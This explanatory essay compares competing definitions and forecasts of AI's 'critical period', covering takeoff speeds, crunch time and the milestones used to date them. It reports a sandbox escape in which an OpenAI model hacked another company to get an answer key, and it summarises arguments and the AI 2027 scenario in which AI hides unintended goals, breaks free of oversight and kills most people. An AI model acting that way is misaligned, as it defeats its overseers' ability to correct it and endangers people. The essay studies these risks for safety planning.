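# What "the critical period" in AI development means, and how to compare claims about it

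## What a claim about a critical period contains

People who use the phrase "critical period" in AI development mean a stretch of time in which events will determine how the technology turns out for a very long time afterwards. Researchers, company executives and officials refer to it when they argue about what to do first and how long they have to do it. The phrase has no standard definition. Estimates of the period's length run from months to decades, and much of that spread comes from people choosing different events to mark its start and end.

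Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), ran into a small version of the problem in December 2024, on a panel at the DealBook Summit, a yearly business conference in New York. The other panelists were one or two people who think about AI safety and a larger number of venture capitalists and technologists. The columnist Kevin Roose moderated, and The New York Times released the recording as *The A.I. Revolution* (2024).

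Cotra later told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the moderator asked early on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten panellists raised their hands. A couple of questions later, he asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, and eight expected it to create more. Cotra was in neither majority, so by her numbers at least six of the other nine panellists must have given both answers.

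A person could hold both views without contradiction, because ten years from the end of 2024 leaves only about four after 2030, and employers might need longer than that to put the new machines to work. But the panellists Cotra pressed instead asked what AGI really meant and said that it more or less existed already. She worries that this habit falsely reassures people, because those who call today's systems AGI see that little has changed and conclude that AGI is mild. The hand counts come from her memory of the event.

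Speakers use "critical period" just as loosely. At least five meanings are in circulation:

- The passage from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it, which forecasters call takeoff.
- The months in which AI systems can do much of the research on AI safety and people can still control them, which some researchers call crunch time.
- The years in which a capability spreads from the first system that has it into ordinary use across the economy, or diffusion.
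- The time until nobody is in a position to build an AI that destroys civilisation, or the acute risk period.
- The time a government or a rival developer has to act once another party starts to pull ahead, or the response window.

Biologists and people who train neural networks use "critical period" in an unrelated sense, to mean a phase in which a brain or a network is especially sensitive to what it learns.

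### Names for levels of ability

Many of these periods start or end when AI reaches a certain level of ability, so the names for those levels matter a good deal.

AGI is the vaguest of the names. It roughly means AI that does most or all cognitive work at human level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. The OpenAI charter's definition requires human-level performance at "most economically valuable work", and another requires economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Benjamin Larsen, who leads a council on AGI at the World Economic Forum, uses a milder definition, which requires only human-like performance on cognitive tasks in a range of digital settings. Larsen added that some systems can already do this to some extent, though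 perhaps without the "general" part. So a period that starts "at AGI" may already have begun under Larsen's definition but not under the one the DealBook panel heard.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly stopped using the word. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a series of narrower milestones instead, starting with the Automated Coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company can reach this point while its engineers are still useful, as long as losing the AI would hurt more. The group's forecasting model has a stricter definition, in which AI coders working without humans, on 5 per cent of the company's computing power, must get the work done as fast as human coders would without AI. The milestone is a level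 of ability, so a company can reach it without laying anyone off.

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2024) sets a higher bar, top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. TED-AI beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task that can be done remotely, is at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much. One reader objected that AI might not meet this definition until long after it was winning at everything important. Some engineers deep in the chip supply chain know things about their own operation that an AI would have to learn from them, perhaps for a month, before it could take over. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was underspecified and now sets aside such narrow, job-specific experience.

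To test for TED-AI, the AI Futures Project asks instead whether a system that arrived in the present day, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95 per cent of the remote jobs in the United States. Allowing for preparation answers part of the supply-chain objection. The two tests are similar, but a forecaster who says "TED-AI by 2030" still has to say which one applies. In its mid-2026 forecasts, the AI Futures Project still labels some charts "AGI" and explains that the label means TED-AI.

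Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The definition in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, is similar: AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". How much is vastly? The AI Futures Project has an answer, which is that the gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. For a superintelligent AI researcher, a milestone restricted to AI research, the group writes this in standard deviations:

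*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × [*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)]

If the best researcher were three standard deviations above the median, the AI would have to be nine above it. No real population contains anyone that far above the median, so the group imagines drawing an unlimited number of researchers from parallel Earths. The threshold is defined exactly, but it would be hard to identify the day an AI crossed it.

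An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that comes from AI improving AI in a feedback loop. The phrase goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who warned that a machine could redesign itself in a fast cycle of improvements and leave humans behind. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish the loop from the explosion. They call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion", and even a tenfold speedup from it would fit a decade of AI development into one year. It becomes an explosion only if the cycles run fast enough and do not soon level off. In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, "the intelligence explosion" names the stage that begins once AI has fully automated AI research, and in some simulations it stalls until more computing power is available. A writer who dates a critical period "from the intelligence explosion" could therefore mean the point when AI research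 becomes fully automated or any later point when the resulting progress becomes explosive.

### Ability, use and effect

Reaching one of these levels does not by itself change anything outside the building where it happens. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages. A capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Operational deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or working routines. Societal transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or the relations between states. (A company that runs a model only for its own researchers has deployed it in the ordinary sense of the word, though not in RAND's.)

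Language models drafted most of RAND's text, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it. That is a reason to trace its survey figures back to the original studies before relying on them, though the framework doesn't depend on those figures.

It separates the two questions from the DealBook panel. The 2030 question was about what AI could do, and the jobs question was about what AI would have done to the labour market. Sarma and colleagues give a similar example, in which a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. The length of the gap between the stages is a separate question. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, but software can spread through the cloud almost at once, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own adoption.

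The stage to watch depends on the danger. An AI that can design a pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells access to it, so safety and security measures have to be timed to ability. Policy on jobs and education can be timed to effects, which leaves more time to observe and adjust. Ability is the hardest of the three for outsiders to see, because benchmarks measure narrow tasks and the broad abilities that cause most concern may be impossible to test in a laboratory. When RAND ran crisis exercises on AGI in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

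### The five parts of a claim

A reader can compare one claim about a critical period with another only if each states five things:

1. the starting event;
2. the ending event;
3. whether its author is measuring ability, use or effect;
4. whether it assumes that anyone deliberately slows down;
5. whether its number is a median, a range or part of a scenario.

Authors often leave out the events that start and end a period because a familiar word, such as "takeoff", seems to supply them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts takeoff at the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do all of AI research without people, and continues it to superintelligence and beyond. It counts everything before that start as "timelines". The AI Futures Project sometimes uses the same starting point, but it also publishes takeoff estimates that run from Automated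 Coder to superintelligence, and others from Automated Coder to TED-AI. The period from Automated Coder to superintelligence contains the other two, at least up to superintelligence, so a forecaster with the same beliefs will give a longer estimate for it.

Some ending events are worse than vague, because a government may learn only afterwards that they have happened. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one state's pursuit of a decisive AI weapon might tempt its rivals to act "before their window closes". That window closes when it is too late to act. Any estimate of such a period's length needs to specify an observable event that ends it.

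The AI Futures Project had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Its supplementary notes implied that its dates allowed for non-technical delays, such as government intervention, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Since mid-2026, its forecasts have described what happens if work goes as fast as is technically feasible. A critical period's length estimated on that assumption is therefore not a prediction of what will happen if a government intervenes.

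Cotra describes how an assumption about the default pace of change can go unstated in a political argument. People who fear catastrophe tend to think that AI will by default overturn society in five years, or one, or perhaps a week, and they want to stretch that to about ten. Accelerationists, who want AI to arrive sooner, tend to think its benefits will by default take 50 or 100 years to spread, and they want to cut that to 35. Rob Wiblin, her interviewer, suggested that both camps might be aiming for ten or twenty years. The timelines they want are not quite that close in Cotra's figures, but they are much closer than the timelines they expect. Someone who talks about "a ten-year transition" could therefore be predicting one, asking for AI to slow down, or asking for it to speed up.

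The last part, the kind of number, causes at least as much trouble. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10 per cent chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, a 50 per cent chance by mid-2032 and a 90 per cent chance by 2085. A reader given only the 2032 median would not know that the early figure is five years before it and the late one more than fifty years after. Medians also go out of date. Three months later the group had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

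It also helps to know what the number depends on. The group's simplest model starts from coding uplift, *U*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that *U* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates in mid-2026 were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The time remaining is then

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months.

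Raising the bar from 20 to 32, the median figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The doubling time matters much more, since doubling it doubles the wait. An older method extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR found that one uncertain setting in this method could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The dates in a scenario may differ from the ones its writers think most likely. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a detailed, dated story of AI development, and many readers took the dates as the team's prediction. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. The story's overall pace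 was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began, but that median had shifted by publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move so fast. The scenario has still been useful for tracking the pace of AI development, and by mid-2026 the group judged that reality was moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the story's speed.

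In the course of events Cotra considered most likely, TED-AI would probably arrive in the early 2030s. Within a year, or maybe a couple of years, AI systems could then control enough robots to run the chip factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials needed to make more of themselves. The starting event is clear, apart from the problem with the supply-chain engineer. People could observe the ending event, which concerns use because the robots have to be at work. She gave a loose range for the time between the two events and attached wide uncertainty to it. Although her forecast is careful, she did not say whether she was assuming that governments would leave the factories alone.

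## From human-level to superhuman AI

On one view, the critical period is the takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view much of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined takeoff as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence and sorted takeoffs into three speeds: fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries).

He cared about speed because it would determine what people had time to do. Over decades, governments could pass laws, train experts and try things out. Over months, they could respond, but without much time to test different approaches or settle hard disagreements between countries. Over a few days, they could do almost nothing new, and the outcome would depend on the preparations they had already made.

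Other writers use "hard" and "soft" takeoff for much the same contrast. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Gopal Sarma (2017) describes a hard takeoff as taking minutes to days and a soft one as taking perhaps many months or years, with no precise boundary between them. A soft takeoff may give people a chance to step in if the first systems have serious design flaws.

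### The case for takeoff as the critical period

The argument is that somewhere between human-level AI and superintelligence, people stop being able to understand what AI systems are doing and to correct them when they go wrong. After that, developers can no longer repair their mistakes and are left with whatever goals the systems have.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if companies and countries keep racing. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he argues that progress will be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for anyone to follow.

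Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Rodriguez asked why that wouldn't work for AI, and brought up the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test sandbox and hacked a separate company in search of an answer key. Presumably OpenAI would learn from that and make a repeat less likely. Kokotajlo replied that some failures stay hidden. An AI that understands its situation and has goals its developers didn't intend might hide those goals until it no longer needed to. Developers can't simply run a test for this.

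Kokotajlo also expects the time spent on repairs to add up. Developers may change methods several times on the way to superintelligence, with many training runs for each method, and may have to stop more than once and start again with a different design. Safety measures would also add expense, as seat belts and airbags do to a car, and slow companies down. Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence, one that shares human values, while going as fast as possible.

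*AI 2027* illustrates how people could lose the chance to correct AI years before a catastrophe. In the version where the race continues, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and build successors that share the systems' goals instead of the developers'. People still formally approve some decisions but have little real power. Lifland told AXRP that the AIs are in no rush. They wait until they could survive without people, then kill almost everyone in 2030.

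The team also wrote an ending that goes better, in which the leading company slows down for a few months and aligns its systems. They tried for a while to write one in which alignment takes much longer and things still go well, but they couldn't make the geopolitics seem realistic.

Sarma draws nearly the opposite lesson about speed. He argues that if developers get the first self-improving systems right, a hard takeoff should disrupt the world less than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. That may be true, but Kokotajlo's worry is that developers won't be able to tell whether they got the systems right. Hidden goals would be a problem at any speed, but researchers would have a better chance of finding them in ten years than in ten weeks, so Kokotajlo's case is much stronger if takeoff is short.

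### Davidson's 2023 model

For several years, the most detailed attempt to estimate how short the transition from human-level to superhuman AI might be came from Tom Davidson, who worked on the question for Open Philanthropy. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from an earlier starting point than Bostrom did. It runs from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson thought the more important disagreement was about this earlier stretch, when AI is still below human level but already has a huge impact.

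"Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the changes needed to use the AI, and could make them within a year if they treated it as a priority. They need not actually do so, because Davidson was measuring ability. Developers must also have enough chips to run all the copies that the work requires. Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. World output was about $100 trillion and around half of it went to labour, so AI that could do a fifth of that work, as at the starting event, could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy. The 20 per cent threshold is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson says. Five per cent might come from one success such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy.

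The full report, which Open Philanthropy published, treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the extra training needed to get from the 20 per cent AI to the 100 per cent AI. Davidson measures it in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were more computing power:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and making an AI model three times larger takes about ten times the training computation, which suggests a small gap. Economic history suggests a larger gap, because since 1700 people have probably automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive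 tasks of that time, most of them in farming, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest.

Davidson then worked out the speed in steps:

1. With human effort alone, effective compute would grow about half an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) each year. Four orders of magnitude at that rate take 8 years.
2. A more careful simulation of human investment, with its bottlenecks, lengthened this to about 12 years.
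3. When he let AI do a growing share of the research and add to economic growth, takeoff fell to about 5 years.
4. Finally he ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. The median was 2.9 years, and the middle 80 per cent of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Part of the last drop comes from the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work. If it is, AI would already be doing much of the research by the time it could do a fifth of other work.

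Davidson adjusted these results for things the model left out. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he estimated about a 25 per cent chance that takeoff would last less than a year, 50 per cent for less than three years and 80 per cent for less than ten. He also published odds for a faster takeoff, 40, 70 and 90 per cent for the same lengths, but these apply only if AGI is much easier to build than he thought. His median estimate for training AGI with 2020 algorithms was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, more than 300 billion times the size of a training run that developers had already done. The faster odds assume 10³¹. Takeoff is shorter if AGI is easier to build, partly because developers would reach the starting event while using only a small share of the world's chips, and could then scale up quickly by using a larger share.

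He separately guessed that the period Bostrom discussed, from AGI to superintelligence, would probably take less than a year unless people chose to go slower. He reasoned that AGI could multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and that the efficiency of algorithms was already doubling about once a year.

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 when he built it, but computing power and algorithms improved faster than he expected. With newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His estimates of how long the transition would take are also out of date, because developers would cross the same gap sooner with faster growth. His way of modelling research has held up better. It assumes that each gain in software takes more effort than the last, and the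 AI Futures Project's current model follows a similar pattern.

### The lengths in *AI 2027*

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates the time from the arrival of a "superhuman coder" inside an AI company to superintelligence. A superhuman coder is an AI that does coding work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for each of its human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it would arrive in March 2027, as it does in the scenario.

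For each step between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional chips, then divided by the speed-up they expected from AI. A superhuman coder might write code a hundred times faster than the human staff, but they thought it would speed up overall research only about fivefold, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

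Without help from AI, human researchers would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI vastly better than the best human researchers. With AI making research 25 times as fast, that becomes about nine months. The speed-up grows along the way, and the median forecast dates for the two milestones are only four months apart.

| Milestone | Median date (80 per cent range) | Date in the story | Speed-up of research |
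|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

Takeoff lasts nine months in the story and about thirteen in the median forecast. The forecast's range matters more than that difference, because it includes a ten per cent chance that takeoff lasts less than three months and a ten per cent chance that it lasts more than seven decades.

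The human-only times are the weakest part of the method, as Lifland admitted on AXRP. Nobody has much idea how to estimate them. For the last step, from the superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence, the median was 95 years and the 80 per cent range ran from 2.4 years to a million years. Giving a range that wide is close to saying "we don't know", so the median deserves little trust.

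### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these forecasts with a single model that covers AI development in three stages, from the present to superintelligence and beyond.

The first stage is the automation of coding, which ends with the Automated Coder. When that milestone will arrive is a separate forecast. The Automated Coder is a lower bar than the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* because it only has to replace a company's existing engineers, rather than a workforce 30 times larger and 30 times faster.

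In the second stage, AI catches up with people in research taste, which means skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding alone has limited benefit, because a company's chips can run only so many experiments. Lifland thought the model limited the speed-up to about 15 times, even with unlimited coding labour. With better taste, a company learns more from each experiment. The stage goes faster if AI already has good taste when coding becomes automatic and its taste then improves quickly. It ends with the superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.

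In the third stage, the intelligence explosion, AI systems do all the research. The model tracks their progress past the superintelligent AI researcher, TED-AI and general superintelligence towards the limits of intelligence. The group calls its conversion from research skill to general ability very rough, so the dates for TED-AI and superintelligence are less reliable than those for AI research. Some simulations go from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in only months, while in others a lack of chips stalls the explosion.

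Lifland told AXRP that which of these outcomes occurs depends largely on two numbers. One is β, the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research needed to make software ten times as efficient. The other is *m*, the number of tenfold increases in research effort that each tenfold gain in efficiency produces through better research taste. If *m* is larger than β, progress keeps accelerating until it nears the limits of intelligence. If *m* is smaller, better taste alone can't sustain the acceleration.

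This affects the length of takeoff by changing how long each successive doubling of research speed takes. With the median settings behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, each would take 1.2 times as long if taste were the only thing improving. Going from a 5-fold to a 2,000-fold speed-up takes almost nine doublings. If the first took four months, all nine would take about 13 months at the old ratio and nearly seven years at the new one. The actual forecasts are closer together because the number of chips grows over time in the new model but not in the old one.

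With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26 per cent chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43 per cent chance in under three years. He then raised these to 30 and 60 per cent. The model leaves out AI that designs and builds better chips or automates the wider economy, and he thought a year might be long enough for these to make a substantial difference. AI companies might also shift to kinds of research that need fewer chips. His overall median for the transition is two years, while the median simulation took about five, so his estimate depends heavily on his judgement about what the model is missing.

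He also gives a one-in-five chance that the same transition takes more than about ten years. His median for getting from Automated Coder to TED-AI is a year and a quarter.

Kokotajlo likewise moved some probability from slower takeoffs to faster ones, and his median estimate for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was about a year and a half. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on the date of the Automated Coder, and thinks disagreement about how to model takeoff matters more at this stage than the evidence for any particular number. In the model, an early Automated Coder tends to come with a fast takeoff, but Kokotajlo suspects a late one might bring an extremely fast takeoff because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

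The AI Futures Project changed the model again in August 2026. Earlier versions assumed that AI systems benefit from a better algorithm immediately, but in practice a company must first train a new model with it. Adding these training runs to the simulation made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. However, early results from P-Zero Research, which was preparing an evaluation of AI systems' research taste, pointed toward faster takeoff and led Lifland to expect taste to improve faster than he had assumed.

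Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, published his own estimates for the first time in the same update. To account for the missing chip research, he capped the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI, giving each simulation an equal chance of a cap of two years, five years, ten years or none. In half of his simulations, TED-AI therefore arrives within five years of the Automated Coder, regardless of the rest of the model. He also gave each simulation a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum, in case real research has delays that an idealised model leaves out.

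Calculating these lengths by subtracting published median dates can be misleading. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, his median date for TED-AI was about three years after his median date for the Automated Coder, yet his median for the time between them was 1.25 years. These figures can be consistent. Suppose the Automated Coder might arrive in 4, 6 or 9 years, TED-AI might follow 1, 2 or 9 years later, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The median for the Automated Coder is 6 years and the median gap is 2, but the median of the nine totals is 10. The long possible delays make the median date for TED-AI later without changing the median gap.

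### What each estimate counts

Each of these forecasts is about "takeoff", but they start and stop at different events.

| Source | Starting event | Ending event | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Three speeds: minutes to days, months to years, decades to centuries |
| Davidson, whole economy | AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100 per cent | Median 3 years; 80 per cent range 0.3 to 20 |
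| Davidson, AI research only | AI could readily automate 20 per cent of software and hardware research | AI could readily automate 100 per cent of it | Median 5 years; 80 per cent range 1 to 25 |
| Davidson, separate guess | AGI | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, forecast | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year; 80 per cent range 3 months to over 70 years |
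| *AI 2027*, story | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 9 months |
| Lifland on AXRP | Automated Coder | TED-AI | Median 1.25 years |
| Lifland on AXRP | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Median 2 years; 80th percentile about 10 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1.5 years |

Davidson's main period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so we can infer almost nothing from his median of three years about how long Bostrom's takeoff would last. His guess of under a year is the figure comparable to Bostrom's speeds. *AI 2027* measures the period from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's current model measures from Automated Coder to the same endpoint, and its period is longer partly because Automated Coder is an easier milestone. When the project compared both models starting from the superhuman coder, the new one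 still gave a 38 per cent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

"Takeoff" can also mean different things. A written summary of Kokotajlo's 2026 interview dates "AI takeoff" as though it were a single event, the full automation of AI research, while the researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff by economic growth.

The central estimates from Davidson, Kokotajlo and Lifland all fall in Bostrom's moderate range of months or years, although Davidson gave about a 10 per cent chance that his longer stretch would take under three months. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would deliberately lengthen takeoff.

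In Kokotajlo's argument, takeoff is critical because it includes the moment when people can no longer correct the systems. No row of the table ends with that event. Davidson wrote that his framework could not predict when AI would understand its own situation or become better than people at deception. He guessed, though, that AI would probably be able to do more than 85 per cent of cognitive tasks before it could overpower humanity, and that it very likely could overpower humanity by the time it could do 100 per cent. That would put the event late in his period and around the start of Bostrom's. In *AI 2027*, too, it comes before superintelligence, once AI systems have taken over the research and are training their own successors. A government that planned around Lifland's median of two years from Automated Coder to superintelligence might therefore have much less than two years to correct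 the systems.

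## The months in which AI could do safety research

Some researchers think the critical period is only the part of takeoff called crunch time, when AI could do much of the safety research. Crunch time starts once AI has largely automated AI research and ends when AI becomes too powerful for people to control.

Ajeya Cotra made this case in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, before she moved from Coefficient Giving to METR. 80,000 Hours released the interview in February 2026 with its own written summary.

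### Cotra's window

Cotra imagines the world learning that AI has fully, or almost fully, automated AI research at the leading company. Progress that people had expected to take ten or even thirty years might then take a year or two, or six months. The systems might not be very dangerous yet, but they could quickly become so.

Cotra wants AI companies to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from the next generations of it. No company would want to do this alone, because a rival could overtake it. But companies might be willing to coordinate if it were clear that the world had 6, 12 or 18 months until radical superintelligence.

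Alignment would come first, since the other work depends on AI that people can steer. AI could also find and patch security holes in power grids and weapons systems before attackers used them. In biodefence, it could help detect new pathogens, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment. Cotra is less sure about using AI to improve collective decisions, but AI might find policies that most people could accept, or help rival powers agree on how to divide the resources of space.

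She admits that the plan can sound crazy, because it relies on AI to solve a problem that AI creates. But people have used a technology to counter its own dangers before. For example, cars made drive-by shootings possible, and the police got cars too. With AI, people would have much less time to catch up.

Cotra gave 6, 12 and 18 months as examples of what people might learn from an alarm, and didn't assign them probabilities. Elsewhere in the interview, she treated about 12 months as the default, meaning how long the period would last if no one deliberately slowed down. Like most of the takeoff estimates, this one runs until superintelligence, so people could lose control in less than 12 months.

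Cotra thinks a year is too short. If a clear warning came, she would want the world to spread the same transition over 10 or 20 years. She would rather move forward slowly than stop for ten years and then restart, since a restart could bring a sudden jump. Racing would shorten the time instead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes a simple calculation in which doubling the speed of AI improvement halves the time researchers have to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it.

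Wiblin asked why anyone should wait for crunch time instead of using AI on these problems as soon as it was good enough. Cotra mostly agreed, but she expects two things to change once AI can do AI research. There would be too little time left for projects that take years to produce results, so people should build stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment beforehand. And if AI were still bad at biodefence or moral philosophy, for example, people could have the automated researchers work on improving those skills.

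### When the window would be no use

For Cotra's plan to work, there has to be a period when AI can transform safety research but people can still control the AI. People have to notice this period approaching, and it has to last at least six months to a year without a drastic slowdown.

This period may be hard to notice. AI systems soon reach the top scores on benchmarks, and Cotra doesn't think a perfect score on the ones in use in 2025 would show that an AI could take over the world. She would look at whether a company's researchers were making discoveries faster than before. That sign would be clear but late, and a company well ahead of its rivals might keep it secret.

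The plan fails completely if AI goes from some threshold of generality to superintelligence within days or weeks. People probably wouldn't notice until it was too late.

Using AI for safety research could also fail despite plenty of warning. Suppose the first automated researchers are brilliant at AI research but bad at everything else, including safety research. They might only be able to make later models learn from fewer examples. Wiblin pointed out that such a narrow system wouldn't be very dangerous itself. Cotra worried that it might find a design for a general superintelligence, after months in which people knew what was happening but had no AI that could help with safety.

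She thinks a milder version of this is likely. AI will probably be worse at tasks that look less like coding and machine learning. Fortunately, much alignment research does look like machine learning, but negotiation and policy design don't. Dangerous abilities could also arrive before protective ones. For example, a system might be able to design viruses before any system can work out how to stop them.

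### Bowman's and Carlsmith's versions

Sam Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic. His essay *The Checklist* (2024), a personal view and not a company commitment, divides the path to superhuman AI into three "chapters".

The first chapter is preparation and lasts until transformative AI arrives, roughly AI that could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research. In the second, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", the best models have reached that level but aren't dramatically superhuman in most fields. They speed up both capability and safety research, and people can still loosely follow what they do. By the third chapter, AI is broadly superhuman, and a company that hasn't solved the main safety problems probably can't recover from a major mistake. Bowman left that chapter's checklist empty because he hopes there will be nothing left to put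 on it.

Bowman's second chapter, the homework phase, may end at about the point where Cotra's crunch time begins, although the two periods sound alike. Bowman wrote that the chapter could end abruptly if AI-assisted research reached "intelligence-explosion level", and Cotra's alarm goes off when an intelligence explosion is starting. A company that waited for her alarm before using AI for alignment work could therefore miss most of the homework phase. The two periods overlap more if AI can replace human researchers for a while without setting off an explosion.

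Bowman thought substantially superhuman systems might follow transformative AI within "just a few months or years". One reader replied that developers should plan for a much longer gap, perhaps at least five years.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), defines the period by what AI can do and gives no number of months. AI is in what he calls the "sweet spot" when it could radically improve people's ability to make AI safe, judge its risks or restrain its development, but has no realistic way to take power from humanity. This period can start before AI research is automated. People can make it last longer by improving their defences, for example by using AI to fix insecure software.

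Carlsmith calls the period after the sweet spot the "spicy zone", when AI could take over and people are relying on it not to want to. He thinks AI could still do safety research then, but only if developers had made enough progress on shaping its motives.

Carlsmith isn't sure there will be a sweet spot. AI might already be able to overpower people by the time it could help them much, or it might improve so fast that the sweet spot ends almost immediately. If people can hold AI development back for only a limited time, he sees a case for doing so during the sweet spot, when each extra month allows more research by AI. But he concedes that earlier restraint might make later restraint easier, and that people have good reason to doubt a developer who promises to race to the edge of danger and then slow down.

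On forums where safety researchers discuss their work, "early crunch time" can mean an even narrower period, from the day a company finishes training its first model that could cause a catastrophe if handled carelessly to the day the company starts using that model internally. Researchers could finally test their methods on such a model, but each day of delay might cost the company a billion dollars in revenue. On this view, it is worth spending months on practice experiments now to save a few days during that period. One objection is that a company that keeps swapping parts of its AI system in and out might never have a clear day on which it finished the dangerous model.

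| Usage | Starting event | Ending event | Length given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's crunch time | AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research | AI is too powerful to control | About 12 months by default |
| Bowman's second chapter | AI could replace people in all remote jobs | AI is broadly superhuman, or an intelligence explosion begins | A few months or years |
| Carlsmith's sweet spot | AI could radically improve safety work | AI has a realistic way to overpower humanity | None |
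| "Early crunch time" | A company trains its first potentially catastrophic model | The company starts using it internally | None |

### What the companies plan

Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do more and more of their safety work, though some are more explicit than others about a crunch time.

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it argues that such a system could also work as a safety or alignment researcher. The company admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that alignment may not keep up with capabilities. It says it would slow or stop development if the risk became unacceptable.

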